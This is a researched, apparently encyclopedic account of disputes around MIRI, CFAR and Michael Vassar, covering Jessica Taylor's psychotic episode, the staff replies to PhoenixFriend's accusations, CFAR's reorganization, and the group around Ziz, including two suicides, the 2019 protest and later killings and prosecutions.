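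Alexander and Taylor also disagreed about whether some of her ideas had been signs of illness. Taylor complained that people around MIRI would not discuss these ideas openly. Alexander replied that MIRI had been right to be concerned when she talked about demons and auras while borderline psychotic. He also seemed to call such talk a psychiatric emergency.

Taylor found this frightening, since a psychiatrist's opinion can help put someone in a hospital against their will. She said her claims had been modest. She had thought "aura" was no vaguer than "charisma", and had wanted to discuss what might lie behind talk of demons because Bruylant had explained his own condition in those terms. She thought some of the habits and ways of thinking that people unknowingly pick up from each other might be harmful. She pointed out that many Christians and New Age believers talk about demons or auras without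 anyone calling an ambulance, and that Alexander had himself called Vassar a "witch" at a meetup.

A critic replied that what matters is how far a belief departs from the person's earlier ones. A churchgoer who mentions demons is repeating what the people around them believe, but if a committed materialist suddenly starts to believe in demons literally, friends have good reason to worry. Psychiatrists similarly do not normally count a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the patient's culture or religion. But the critic's argument applies only if the person means talk of demons literally, and Taylor said she had not meant it that way.

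Much of the dispute came from one ambiguous pronoun. Alexander had written that "treating it as a psychiatric emergency is warranted", and Taylor thought "it" meant talk of demons and auras. He explained that he meant psychosis, of which such talk might be a symptom. Taylor added a correction to *Occupational Infohazards* and noted that the part of her argument that depended on her original reading was questionable.

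Taylor and Alexander had already settled a related disagreement in October. Taylor remembered Alexander telling her that anyone who had had a psychotic break should take antipsychotic drugs for life. Alexander did not recall his exact words, but said that if he had said this he was wrong, and apologized. He wrote that lifelong medication might suit some people with schizophrenia, but that after a first episode of the illness it seemed reasonable to continue for about a year, then stop and see what happened. He added that he would respect a patient's refusal if the patient understood the risks.

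Alexander still thought that friends should treat psychosis as urgent, because some episodes end in suicide, jail or lasting disability. He compared arguing someone out of a strange belief to giving painkillers to a person having a heart attack. Taylor agreed that by the time she was losing sleep, she needed emergency treatment. Earlier, she had feared that people would call her crazy for her odd ideas without discussing them. Alexander agreed completely that friends should first talk with the person and try to decide together what would count as a reason to seek treatment.

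### Yudkowsky's criticism and the votes

Many readers took Alexander's comment as proof that Taylor had hidden the real story. Aella, a blogger and close friend of Zoe Curzi, had already written that Taylor's post felt "sort of dishonest", as if something were trying to slip into her mind unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that he thought he felt the same way, and cited the missing information about Vassar as a reason. According to Taylor, he and others thought the omission was large enough to make her post misleading.

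Taylor's post did name Vassar as someone she was collaborating with in 2017, and it reported Salamon's complaint about him. It also mentioned her psychedelic use, which she said she added a few hours after publication, when someone told her it was relevant. But a reader who did not know Vassar would not have learned from the post that several people who became ill were his friends, or that he recommended psychedelics. Taylor accepted that she could have connected her remarks about him more clearly, but said doing so would not have changed the text much.

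Another commenter accused Taylor of a double standard, saying she treated her breakdown as a terrible injury when discussing MIRI but as hardly worth blaming anyone for when discussing Vassar. Taylor answered that she had described both the harm and what she gained from it. She added that people who leave a harmful group have nearly always talked with someone who encouraged them to see what was wrong with it. This is true, and a good reason not to treat Vassar's criticism of MIRI as sinister in itself, but it does not explain why she said so little about him in a post on the causes of her illness.

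Taylor's post had a score above +200 before Alexander commented. By 18 December 2021 it had fallen to +61, while his comment had reached +382. Taylor concluded that readers thought he had discredited her. At one point her post had a score of 59 from 154 votes, so many readers had upvoted it and many had downvoted it.

Alexander's comment was probably not the only reason for the fall. Aella and someone who had worked at both CFAR and MIRI were angry that Taylor had drawn attention away from Curzi and Leverage just as people were beginning to discuss them. The votes are also a poor measure of whether Alexander was right, because few voters could have checked what he wrote and those who voted early had not seen his update.

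### Later accusations

Alexander had banned Vassar from meetups for readers of his blog before 2021, for several reasons, including the breakdowns. He listed the ban on his blog but did not publicize it further, to avoid destroying Vassar's reputation. The list disappeared when he took the blog down. A volunteer later invited Vassar to speak at an online meetup for the same readers, apparently without knowing about the ban. The volunteer afterwards called the invitation a mistake because Vassar's talk had been incoherent and in places offensive.

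In July 2023, Davis published *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, part of a long memoir. It is mostly about his dispute with Yudkowsky and Alexander over how people should define words. Vassar and Taylor were among the friends who took his side. When Davis defended Vassar in 2021, he was defending an ally, and he was already at odds with Yudkowsky and Alexander, the two best-known people on the other side.

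*Evil is bad actually*, which had appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum by April 2026, is much harsher on Vassar than Alexander, who had thought that Vassar meant well. It accuses Vassar of a wide range of cult-like behavior and describes, partly from firsthand experience, lasting psychological harm to people in the same social circles. It also warns that many of the people cited as sources can seem unhinged.

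Readers disagreed about how much the post proved. One considered it a convincing account of grave harm and was alarmed that others did not react more strongly. Another thought the main concrete behavior it alleged was strange but unlikely to have done so much damage. The post adds at least one firsthand account to those from 2021. However, it appeared years after Alexander's comment had made Vassar notorious, so its sources may have interpreted their experiences partly through Alexander's theory.

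*Adele Lopez's Shortform* criticized the community's leaders instead. Lopez was upset by what she saw as a blasé attitude toward psychosis among rationalists, and thought that neither CFAR's leaders nor the community at large had responded appropriately. Her complaint does not depend on whether Vassar caused any of the breakdowns. By October 2017, Vassar, Taylor's friends and several people at MIRI and CFAR had reason to know that something was wrong. Four years later, they were still trying to work out in a comment thread who had become ill first.

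## The pseudonymous account of CFAR and its staff's replies

In the comments on Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Scott Alexander had traced most of the breakdowns to Michael Vassar's circle. Someone using the name PhoenixFriend objected in the same thread, writing that at least four people who worked in some capacity with CFAR or MIRI had become psychotic without listening to Vassar's talk about a corrupt society. PhoenixFriend also wrote that it was distressing to see CFAR's defenders single out Vassar over drugs when psychedelics were common among CFAR's own leaders. The rest of the comment was a long list of accusations about working at CFAR.

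Three people who had worked at CFAR replied at length. Duncan Sabien was there full-time from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years. Eli Tyre worked there from 2016 to 2020. The third was Anna Salamon, the person PhoenixFriend criticized most.

| PhoenixFriend's charge | Sabien | Tyre | Salamon |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four people who worked with CFAR or MIRI, and had not listened to Vassar, had psychotic episodes | Surprised; knew of none among people he had worked with for more than 20 hours | Knew of none among past or present CFAR staff | No separate answer |
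| Psychedelic use was common among leaders and spread by imitation | Noticed no such habit | Saw no sign of it; heard Salamon call psychedelics destabilizing | No separate answer |
| Junior staff could hardly avoid debugging by leaders, who could avoid it themselves | More extreme than what he saw, but not absurd | False in his experience | True of at least three people, probably not of most |
| Staff had to attend circling with their leaders | Close to his experience | No separate answer | Deferred to Sabien's account |
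| Staff felt strong pressure to defer to Salamon | Saw people defer, but freely | Deferred too readily himself early on | True, and partly her doing |
| Staff grew alienated from outsiders and looked down on them as "normies" | The opposite of his experience | No separate answer | Not her experience |
| Leaders used "narrative warfare" to blame staff and each other | Outright false, as far as he could tell | No separate answer | Mostly or almost entirely false |

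Tyre answered only the first three charges in detail, as a sample. He thought several of the others were flatly false and that many more badly distorted real events.

Salamon conceded the most, although she had the most to lose. She showed a first draft of her reply to a CFAR colleague, who thought it would make strangers believe things had been worse than they were. She rewrote it to stress her disagreements, then said publicly that she worried the new version was less welcoming to someone who probably found it hard to speak up. She kept her concessions even in the version meant to protect CFAR's reputation, so they are probably the most reliable statements in the exchange.

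Because PhoenixFriend used a pseudonym, readers could not check when the writer had been at CFAR or what job they had held. Salamon was pretty sure she knew who the writer was and promised not to say. She believed PhoenixFriend had seen real problems but had perhaps generalized too far from them.

### Psychosis and psychedelics

PhoenixFriend's claim about psychosis and Tyre's denial can both be true, because Tyre was talking about CFAR's staff, while PhoenixFriend was counting anyone who had worked with CFAR or MIRI. That count would include the two former MIRI employees Taylor knew of, who had hardly talked with Vassar. Sabien pointed out that CFAR used five or ten volunteers at each workshop, month after month, so PhoenixFriend might have had some 500 people in mind. A count that loose is poor evidence about CFAR as an employer, but if it is accurate, it weakens Alexander's theory.

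The evidence on psychedelics mostly contradicts PhoenixFriend. Sabien remembered one colleague speaking quietly, away from work, about a psychedelic experience. He also remembered staff immediately discouraging workshop guests who brought the subject up. Another former employee, who worked full-time at CFAR from 2014 into 2016, said CFAR strongly discouraged staff from discussing psychedelics or polyphasic sleep (sleeping in several short stretches a day) at workshops.

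One person did support PhoenixFriend, a guest instructor at one workshop who had attended many CFAR events in 2014 and 2015. From what they had seen or heard at the time, they confirmed three of the charges, including the one about psychedelics. Nothing in the list contradicted their experience, but they did not remember much detail.

Some leaders may well have taken psychedelics in private. Tyre neither drinks nor takes psychedelics, and his colleagues knew this, so he is one of the last people they would have told. But a habit can only spread by imitation if people see it, and three employees whose time at CFAR covers 2014 to 2020 did not see this one. Salamon touched on the subject in CFAR's main fundraising post, *What's going on at CFAR?*, from the end of 2025. She compared the old staff to a touring band, worn out by travel and emotional intensity but without the substance abuse. This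 does not quite answer the charge, since people can take psychedelics without abusing them.

### When the boss is also the debugger

At CFAR, debugging was supposed to mean helping someone with a problem they had chosen to work on. Tyre compared the helper to a midwife. PhoenixFriend wrote that debugging and circling together made it hard for junior employees to maintain the "privacy and integrity" of their minds.

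Therapists also ask for private and embarrassing thoughts, but professional rules keep the therapist out of the rest of the client's life. A therapist normally may not treat an employee or a close friend, has to keep what they hear confidential, and has no say over the client's pay. Clients who dislike a therapist can leave and lose only some time and money.

Suppose instead that an employee keeps putting off planning a workshop, and her boss offers to debug her. She may refuse, but her employer teaches people to overcome this kind of problem, so refusing could suggest that she doesn't want to improve. She agrees, and the boss asks what she feels when she sits down to plan. She feels doubtful that the workshops do any good. She could tell a stranger this without much risk, but her boss decides who gets the next interesting project, so she is tempted to invent a safer reason. If she does,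 the session is useless.

It can be worse if she tells the truth. Her doubt about the workshops may be correct, but because it has come up as the cause of a bug, the natural next step is to get rid of it. The boss believes in the workshops and helps her picture the people they might inspire. She feels better, the boss is pleased, and she goes back to planning. Neither of them can tell whether she was wrong before or just wanted approval, and nobody has checked whether the workshops do any good. When the next project goes to someone else, she will wonder whether her confession was the reason, even if the boss acted in good faith throughout.

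Salamon recognized this danger. She wrote that something "pretty powerfully bad" sometimes happens when people get in touch with their inner feelings while trying to please an onlooker who has power over them. By her count, at least three staff members had gone through extensive debugging that was "sort of forced on them", as a visible expectation of the job or in check-in meetings, though they had not clearly complained. She regretted this, noted that ethical guidelines for therapists had long warned about such harm, and said she meant to avoid extensive debugging by anyone with direct power over the other person. By Tyre's count, CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, so three is a lot, even if they worked there at different times.

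Salamon thought forced debugging was more common in the early years and that it helped quite a bit when Pete Michaud became executive director. Tyre, who arrived in 2016, estimated that he had a deep debugging conversation with Salamon about once every four months, and he sometimes debugged her. He said he could always decline, but admitted that early on he might make big changes in his personal direction because she suggested them, without really seeing why. He did not feel that this had done him major harm, and thought young people often follow role models like this.

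PhoenixFriend also alleged that Salamon described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. Salamon was sure she had not said this. She had talked about getting in touch with one's "quiet desperation", which she believed was already there, and Tyre remembered this too. She had also led many people through "internal double cruxes" about existential risk, an exercise in which two conflicting parts of a person's mind argue until they agree. People often reacted strongly when they first felt that "we might all die". Salamon's distinction between implanting a feeling and uncovering one is reasonable. Either way, someone who brings people to this realization while running an organization that offers to help prevent such a catastrophe gains great influence over them.

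PhoenixFriend also alleged that CFAR's debugging resembled Leverage Research's because both drew on Geoff Anders's Connection Theory. The example was goal factoring, in which people list what they want from a plan, such as going to medical school, and look for other ways to get each thing. Salamon replied that she had taught an early version under another name in 2012, before Anders did any teaching at CFAR, and a participant from that year backed her up. She agreed that Anders had then developed the technique and taught it at many workshops. The technique seems harmless, and its origin matters much less than whether the person using it on someone controls that person's job.

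### Circling at work and at recruiting workshops

PhoenixFriend thought the whole point of circling was to make people emotionally vulnerable. Sabien and Salamon disagreed but accepted that it often had this effect. Salamon said its purpose was to bring into the open what people usually leave unspoken in conversation.

Sabien remembered a time when the staff trusted each other enough to discuss very intimate subjects safely. Then CFAR hired several people, put them into the circling sessions without any introduction, and expected everyone to be as open as they had been the day before. Sabien boycotted the sessions for several months, until someone told him that attending was part of the job. He was senior, so a new employee would have had little chance of staying away. Participants may keep silent or ignore a question, but Salamon acknowledged that some complained their faces gave them away.

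CFAR also used circling at the workshops it ran with MIRI for computer scientists, some of whom hoped for jobs. Salamon called this an error, though she thought it also had huge benefits. Someone familiar with how the staff ran these workshops wrote in 2025 that circling took up about a quarter of the program. This person said it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest and then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the guest was not good enough.

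The same person thought the staff had handled this well overall and knew of nobody the staff had exploited. The website said openly that the workshops were for recruiting, and most or all of the guests had already done a technical interview, so the guests knew that the staff were assessing them. But they could not know how an honest answer about, say, a fear of failure would affect their chances, and people are meant to answer honestly in circling.

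### Deference and "corruption"

PhoenixFriend wrote that people felt a lot of pressure to accept Salamon's judgment if she knew everything they knew about a concern and still disagreed. PhoenixFriend also wrote that when Salamon came to believe in short timelines, a "herd" of employees and volunteers adopted the belief almost overnight, and she pressed the team to act on it. Sabien could neither confirm nor deny the claim about timelines, but he defended Salamon on deference in general. He said he had seen her try hard to stop people from anchoring on her reactions, and he thought the ideas she liked did well because people freely shared her enthusiasm.

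Salamon judged herself more harshly. She agreed that people deferred to her too much and described how she had caused it, mostly without meaning to. She would keep her opinion and reasoning to herself, listen to how someone saw a question, and show them evidence against one of their assumptions. Then she would listen to their new view and do the same again. After several rounds, people had seen their own opinions fail but had had no chance to test hers. She wrote that on some level she had wanted them to defer.

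She also had a list of things she would do differently if she were starting CFAR again in 2012. Sharing information widely with the staff was at the top. She had withheld it, mostly unconsciously, to try to control people and outcomes. She did not think she had been worse about this than leaders of typical organizations.

In another comment, Salamon agreed with Taylor, who had written that she considered CFAR "pretty corrupt" in 2017. When a CFAR board member asked what she meant, Salamon wrote that nobody had embezzled anything and that CFAR was probably less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. She complained that its work had fallen far short of a sincere attempt to increase rationality. She said she had been "manipulating the staff" by telling different people different stories about how doing what she wanted would help save the world, then adjusting the stories to their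 reactions. By her account, she said nothing she believed was false, but she chose what to say more manipulatively than she let on.

This makes her denial of "narrative warfare" only partial. PhoenixFriend had described leaders who compared situations at work to fairy tales or myths, gave colleagues roles in them and drew confident conclusions about who was to blame. Sabien could connect this only with a colleague's talks on "narrativemancy". Salamon remembered one "over-the-top" conversation that partly fit, and some repeated conflicts involving PhoenixFriend. Neither recognized fairy tales as a normal way of managing people at CFAR. But Salamon admits that she used stories to steer her staff, and an employee who noticed could reasonably have called it narrative warfare.

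The former employee who worked at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 gave a more ordinary example of how it drifted from its purpose. Staff used to say that once they ran workshops more efficiently, they would have time for long-term research on rationality. They became much more efficient but used the time they saved to run more programs. Sabien, who had wanted new material, said that CFAR published nothing substantially new in his last year or, as far as he knew, in the three years after that.

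PhoenixFriend also accused CFAR of what Curzi called a "rarity narrative", the belief that a group's work is uniquely important, and this charge got more support. Sabien remembered the attitude and had argued against it. One colleague had told him that Bay Area rationalists had a surprisingly large share of the world's "agentic power", perhaps 1% or 10%. Salamon saw some truth in the charge, mainly because of how she regarded MIRI, though she never thought that CFAR and MIRI were all that mattered. Both said they had kept up relationships outside the community.

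### How colleagues could remember such different places

Some of the disagreement may be because people were describing different years. The guest instructor who supported PhoenixFriend was most involved in 2014 and 2015, before Tyre arrived and mostly before Sabien did, and Salamon agreed that forced debugging was worse in the early years. But this cannot explain all of the disagreement, because PhoenixFriend also described the spread of short timelines, which probably happened around 2017, when both Tyre and Sabien worked there.

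Rank probably mattered too. Sabien said he had a fairly secure position and was "relatively socially oblivious", so he might not have felt pressures that a junior colleague did. PhoenixFriend wrote that people at CFAR's social gatherings could not always tell whether they were at a party, in an interview or on trial. Sabien had never felt this, but he found it credible because CFAR blurred the lines between workshops, the parties afterwards and more intimate alumni events. He also recalled that circling and intense private conversations were most common in roughly the same periods when differences in power were greatest.

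Tyre considered the phrase "rank-and-file" misleading to the point of dishonesty. He said that people at CFAR took turns leading projects, so someone who led one workshop might take orders at the next. But he also said that Salamon was always in a leadership role and that staff were often willing to defer to her. An informal hierarchy can be harder to resist than an official one, because employees have no rules about which requests they may refuse.

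Another commenter suggested that people may avoid doing something in front of a colleague they expect to disapprove. Sabien replied that this had happened to him with a man in the wider community. The man never grossly misbehaved in front of Sabien, and others who had seen the misbehavior assumed Sabien already knew. At CFAR, Sabien had vigorously opposed even small signs of mysticism, so colleagues who liked to talk in myths had good reason to do it elsewhere. This explanation could account for almost any lack of witnesses, and the commenter admitted that it was "sort of paranoid" and hard to test.

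In such a small organization, one bad relationship can also shape a person's whole view of the job. The guest instructor had seen, or at least heard of, Salamon pretending to give people authority and then intervening when they did not do what she expected. The former employee from 2014 to 2016 thought this might reflect an exceptionally bad working relationship between Salamon and one colleague. Salamon similarly doubted that anything like narrative warfare had happened where PhoenixFriend was not involved.

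Salamon offered to provide email addresses so that someone trustworthy could survey past and present staff anonymously. A survey would have been much more informative than the votes on PhoenixFriend's comment. Many readers downvoted the comment, and Salamon thought that a lot of them had not seen the real problems PhoenixFriend saw and would wrongly expect there to be none.

### What CFAR changed

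Salamon said that by October 2021 CFAR had reorganized so that its staff had little power over one another, which she thought left almost no room for forced debugging. But CFAR was also much less active. It spent about five years in what it called hibernation and held no main workshop between 2022 and November 2025. During the break, it tested new material in a small pilot at a summer camp, where it hoped not to "trample" on people with its rationality practices.

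CFAR announced its return on 25 September 2025 in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. About 25 guests would spend four and a half days in a large house with five instructors and a few volunteers, for $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. The announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first, because the workshops may trigger episodes in those prone to them. It also asked guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

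Adele Lopez's complaint about the community's attitude to psychosis began as a reply to this warning. Salamon answered that she had spent some 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem. She said the staff tried to get better at noticing warning signs after an early guest had a manic episode. Around 2018 another guest became ill after trying cannabis, which they had got from another participant without the staff's knowledge. She knew of no other full-blown episodes at or soon after a workshop. One of the two guests had had a milder episode before, and the other possibly had, so the new warning is aimed at the right people, but it depends on them recognizing that it applies to them.

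In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon wrote that she was most troubled by how staff at the old workshops had tried to do things "to" their guests. She had been scared about AI "all the time". She judged guests largely by whether they might work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's ideas, and she was too tired to take much interest in what else they could do. She also thought the instructors had presented themselves as greater authorities than they were.

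Salamon now wants guests to try techniques because the techniques make sense to them, not because an instructor is impressive. One of her reasons is that people who get used to taking strange advice about their minds, in the hope of somehow helping with AI, may later be easy for a cult leader to exploit. CFAR no longer presents itself as a way to reduce the danger from AI. All its instructors work very part-time, partly because many full-time instructors had a very hard time, and partly so that nobody's income and sense of purpose depend on CFAR. Salamon also wrote that its techniques are "iffy at best" when someone uses them to push a colleague harder on a project they themselves care about, which is close to PhoenixFriend's complaint.

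Salamon wrote that the problem of power over guests "looks solved". She cited a November 2025 workshop where the instructors felt relaxed, guests found one another friendly, and the most popular exercise was one that used to leave many people feeling hurried or attacked. This is encouraging, but one workshop cannot show much about a rare harm. If 5% of guests still had a bad experience, more than a quarter of workshops with 25 guests would include no such guest. Salamon is also CFAR's executive director, according to its fundraising page, and said in 2021 that forced debugging declined as the organization became less centered around her.

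She listed principles that readers might wrongly assume CFAR holds, including safety and "full protection" as a maximum priority. CFAR cares about safety, she wrote, but not to the exclusion of everything else. She also acknowledged that Vassar had taught her a lot about rationality and had influenced her change of mind in 2020 about how to run organizations. But she said she would not feel good about having him at an introductory workshop, though she might invite him to an alumni reunion.

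When CFAR announced its return, Sabien wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said some of the staff had not reliably put guests' interests first and had often had hidden agendas. He thought more than 95% of guests had been fine, but he did not trust these staff with anyone he loved. In June 2022 he had emailed one of them to say they should leave any such project to others, and got no reply.

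Readers asked Sabien for specifics, and he said he was being as specific as he could. One reader objected that a warning without details leaves a permanent suspicion that nobody can answer. Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told guests when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She thought her mistakes were in how the group influenced people's thinking, not in how she treated individuals. Another commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually just as biased as those who don't. Salamon's description of how she ranked guests supports part of Sabien's criticism, but his more serious charge, that some staff used particular guests without telling them, rests on his word.

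Sabien's later criticism also makes some of his earlier denials more credible. He said in 2021 that CFAR had never asked him to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and that he was choosing to keep many opinions to himself. He was evidently not a loyal defender of CFAR, so his failure to notice psychedelic use or narrative warfare is stronger evidence than it would be from an admirer.

*What's going on at CFAR?* put CFAR's available money at about $129,000, enough for four months, and asked for $125,000 to $200,000 more. CFAR fell short of its goal. It had expected to run about four workshops in 2026, but after the one in January it scheduled the next for the autumn. In June, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene gave the dates as 30 September to 4 October in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. Most of CFAR's donations before 2020 had come from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for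 MIRI. Salamon has said that if CFAR cannot support itself in its new form, she will close it rather than return to the old one.

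## Two suicides and the group around Ziz

A few of CFAR's angriest critics were former attendees who gathered around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz and attended a CFAR fellowship in 2018. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that this group had split off because it considered CFAR corrupt. Taylor linked the group to the suicides of Maia Pasek and Jay Winterford, both long-time writers on LessWrong. She associated the two deaths with scrupulosity and attempts at mental self-improvement, and thought the group had attracted very scrupulous people without making them less scrupulous.

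Outsiders later called the group "Zizians", and Alexander considered it an offshoot of Vassar's circle. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

### Two people in one brain

Taylor described the group's ideas in *Occupational Infohazards*. Ziz and her friends were trying to free themselves from social conditioning so that they could act on their deepest values without restraint. They called a person "good" only if that person tried to benefit all sentient life, without favoring those nearby. Most of them were vegans, partly to show that people could live by this standard. Many utilitarian philosophers accept a similar ideal, though few expect anyone to meet it all the time.

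The group also believed that every brain holds two people, because it has two halves and most of its structures come in pairs. In their view, one half might be good while the other was selfish and cooperated only with those who made decisions as it did. Members thought they could tell the two apart by letting one half sleep while the other stayed awake.

This idea has a little science behind it. When surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's halves to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to things the other has not seen. In an intact brain, though, the halves exchange signals constantly. People, unlike dolphins, do not sleep with half the brain at a time, and someone who tries will probably just lose sleep. Taylor noted that losing sleep was itself risky, since it had played a part in her own breakdown.

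The theory could be especially harmful to a scrupulous person. Someone ashamed of a selfish thought can usually be persuaded that everyone has such thoughts. On Ziz's theory, the thought might come from a second person in the same head who would always be selfish. Introspection could not disprove this, because everyone has mixed motives and anyone looking for two characters will find signs of both.

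Ziz treated the theory as an infohazard, an idea that harms people who learn it, and made Taylor promise to keep it secret before explaining it. Ziz later published it on her blog, on a page called "Infohazardous Glossary". Taylor thought the title made the contents sound like powerful occult knowledge.

### Maia Pasek and Jay Winterford

Taylor heard about Pasek's death from Ziz in 2018 or 2019. As she remembers the story, Pasek had experimented with sleeping one half of the brain at a time and had concluded that one half was good and the other selfish. The two halves came into conflict, and one of them resolved to end Pasek's life if certain conditions arose. Pasek announced that they had arisen, and then died by suicide.

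This is Taylor's memory of what Ziz told her two or three years earlier. Ziz apparently did not witness the death; Taylor added a correction after a commenter reported that Pasek was in Poland then, away from Ziz. Pasek had written about some of the experiments on a personal blog, so Ziz is not the only source for those. But Ziz believed in the theory, and so had a reason to explain the death by it. Suicide usually has several causes, and we can't tell from the story whether the theory made Pasek want to die or only gave Pasek a way to describe despair that had other causes.

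Winterford died in 2020, and Taylor learned of it months later. Some months before the death, Winterford had written an essay, which Winterford labeled an infohazard, about suicidality, evil, domination and Roko's basilisk, the argument about punishment by a future AI. The essay later disappeared from Winterford's website, but a web archive has a copy. It shows that Winterford was thinking about some of the same things that had tormented Taylor in 2017. Taylor wrote much less about Winterford's dealings with Ziz, so the evidence for that connection is mostly her word.

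### Did people hide how they died?

In her second post, Taylor accused many people, including herself, of concealing the circumstances of both deaths because they regarded them as infohazards. She had told a friend what Ziz said about Pasek, decided this was a mistake, and asked the friend not to repeat it. She did not realize until the week she wrote the post that she had been helping to hide how someone died, and when she did, she screamed. She reasoned that a court could have made her testify despite her promise to Ziz, so the promise had no moral force either.

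Taylor also noticed how little people discussed the deaths. A LessWrong post about Winterford's death included almost nothing about Winterford's state of mind and did not link to the essay. When Taylor linked to the essay in October, the only response was indirect, an objection that nobody central to MIRI had invented Roko's basilisk. Taylor thought the person who objected cared more about avoiding blame than about why Winterford had died.

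Taylor held the community's leaders partly responsible for Ziz's secrecy. She said they had encouraged Ziz to consider that she might do the world more harm than good, partly because Ziz was willing to reveal information. Taylor argued that Ziz was following their general advice when she demanded secrecy about Pasek, whether or not they would have approved in this case.

A critic answered that the accusation was almost wholly unsubstantiated, except possibly in Pasek's case, where Ziz's own circle had done the hiding. The critic thought the silence needed no special explanation, since people dislike talking about suicide and neither Pasek nor Winterford was a public figure. The post about Winterford also seemed to be a tribute, where an analysis of the causes of death would be out of place. Taylor had also raised the possibility that people were being "picked off one by one" while everyone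 else was too scared to investigate, and the critic asked what evidence she had for something so serious.

Taylor replied that she had kept the secret too, that there were others like her, and that people had ignored Winterford's essay even after she drew attention to it. This adds little support to her earlier claim that the lack of interest was "strong evidence" of a cover-up, because tact would also explain the silence. Suicide-prevention groups also advise people not to publicize the details of a death or attribute it to a single cause, because vulnerable readers may identify with the person who died.

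Taylor's best evidence concerns her own illness. Someone who was with her early in her psychosis confirmed that if she had died, most of the relevant information would probably never have reached the internet, partly to protect reputations and partly because people would have said that looking too closely might drive others insane. So at least one person outside Ziz's circle recognized the attitude Taylor described, although this does not show that anyone acted on it after Pasek or Winterford died.

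The critic had not read any explanation of the events before Pasek's death until Taylor published hers. The one lesson the critic took from it was that people should not try new experiments on their own brains, especially when already unwell. The critic thought this too obvious to need saying, but Taylor thought that knowing how someone became so disturbed could protect others who had come across the same ideas. Taylor has the better argument here, because the advice was evidently not obvious to the people doing the experiments.

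### The protest at Westminster Woods

On 15 November 2019, LaSota and three friends, Alexander Leatham, Emma Borhanian and Gwen Danielson, blocked the entrances to Westminster Woods, a retreat center in Sonoma County, California, with an old school bus and a truck. A CFAR alumni reunion was about to start there. The four planned to hand out flyers accusing CFAR of straying from its mission, according to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), an article based largely on court and police records. They wore Guy Fawkes masks, black robes and gloves. Eighteen schoolchildren and their teachers, who had nothing to do with CFAR, were already on the property.

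The camp's director asked the four to leave and called the authorities when they refused. A second caller reported that one protester was "possibly armed with a gun". The caller was afraid to hang up because Leatham had come into the main office in a mask and robe. The sheriff's office sent for a SWAT team, a bomb squad, dog handlers and a helicopter. Officers took the children away in an armored vehicle. The officers also found a man crouching beside a building with a hatchet, which he had picked up because he thought there was an active shooter.

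The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office reported in *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019) that the incident began at about 3:40 p.m., and mentioned a report of a gun. Two days after the incident, Sweeney (2019) reported in *Incoherent protesters in Guy Fawkes masks barricade California campground, cops say* that officers had found no gun.

Deputies arrested all four. Prosecutors charged them with felony conspiracy and five misdemeanors, including false imprisonment, trespassing and child cruelty, the last for allegedly traumatizing the children. The four were out on bail within days. They sued the county over their treatment, and Leatham claimed in a sworn declaration that guards had tortured her, which the sheriff's office denies. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 after they stopped coming to court. The criminal case against Leatham had not reached trial by March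 2025.

Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had called the police and falsely said the protesters had a gun. In her October 2021 post she corrected this, writing that the camp's administrators had made the call that brought the SWAT team. She added that a CFAR executive had previously called the police about the group. The first version had frightened her because it suggested that people around CFAR might use armed police against critics. She was also afraid that the protesters might get long jail terms.

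Taylor was already thinking about whistleblowers. When she mentioned possibly exposing MIRI, an acquaintance suggested that she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking American military documents. But what happened to the protesters was a poor guide to what would happen to someone who published an essay. Taylor thought the group had chosen an "unnecessarily risky" way to protest, and masked strangers who block the exits of a camp full of children will alarm the police whatever their flyers say. The protest took place two years after her breakdown, so it doesn't explain her illness, though it helps explain why she stayed silent for so long.

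### The killings and the court cases

Six people have died since 2022 in violence that the authorities connect with the group. As of the latest reports on each case, no one had been convicted over any of the deaths.

By 2022 the four protesters were living in box trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by 80-year-old Curtis Lind. Lind got an order to evict his tenants for unpaid rent. Prosecutors allege that in November 2022, two days before the eviction, Suri Dao lured him out of his trailer by asking for help with a water leak, and that Dao, Leatham and Borhanian attacked him with knives and a sword. Lind shot Borhanian dead, wounded Leatham and survived. Prosecutors charged Leatham and Dao with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. California law allows the murder charge when attackers provoke their victim into killing one of them.

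On 31 December 2022, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026, prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with the murders. The district attorney said she arranged the deaths and did not act alone, but that he did not know who helped her. According to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), he also conceded, "We don't have a smoking gun." Michelle Zajko denies killing her parents.

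Lind was due to testify about the 2022 attack, but on 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, of lying in wait for Lind and killing him to stop him from testifying, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). Hopkins (2025) reported that Snyder pleaded not guilty in March 2025.

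Three days after Lind's death, border agents in northern Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. The authorities had been watching the pair since a hotel employee reported that they were carrying guns and wearing black tactical gear. *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (Ramer, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire. The shootout killed Bauckholt and an agent, David Maland. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder.

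| Death | Person charged with murder | Latest reported state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial repeatedly postponed, as of early 2026 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; denies it |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
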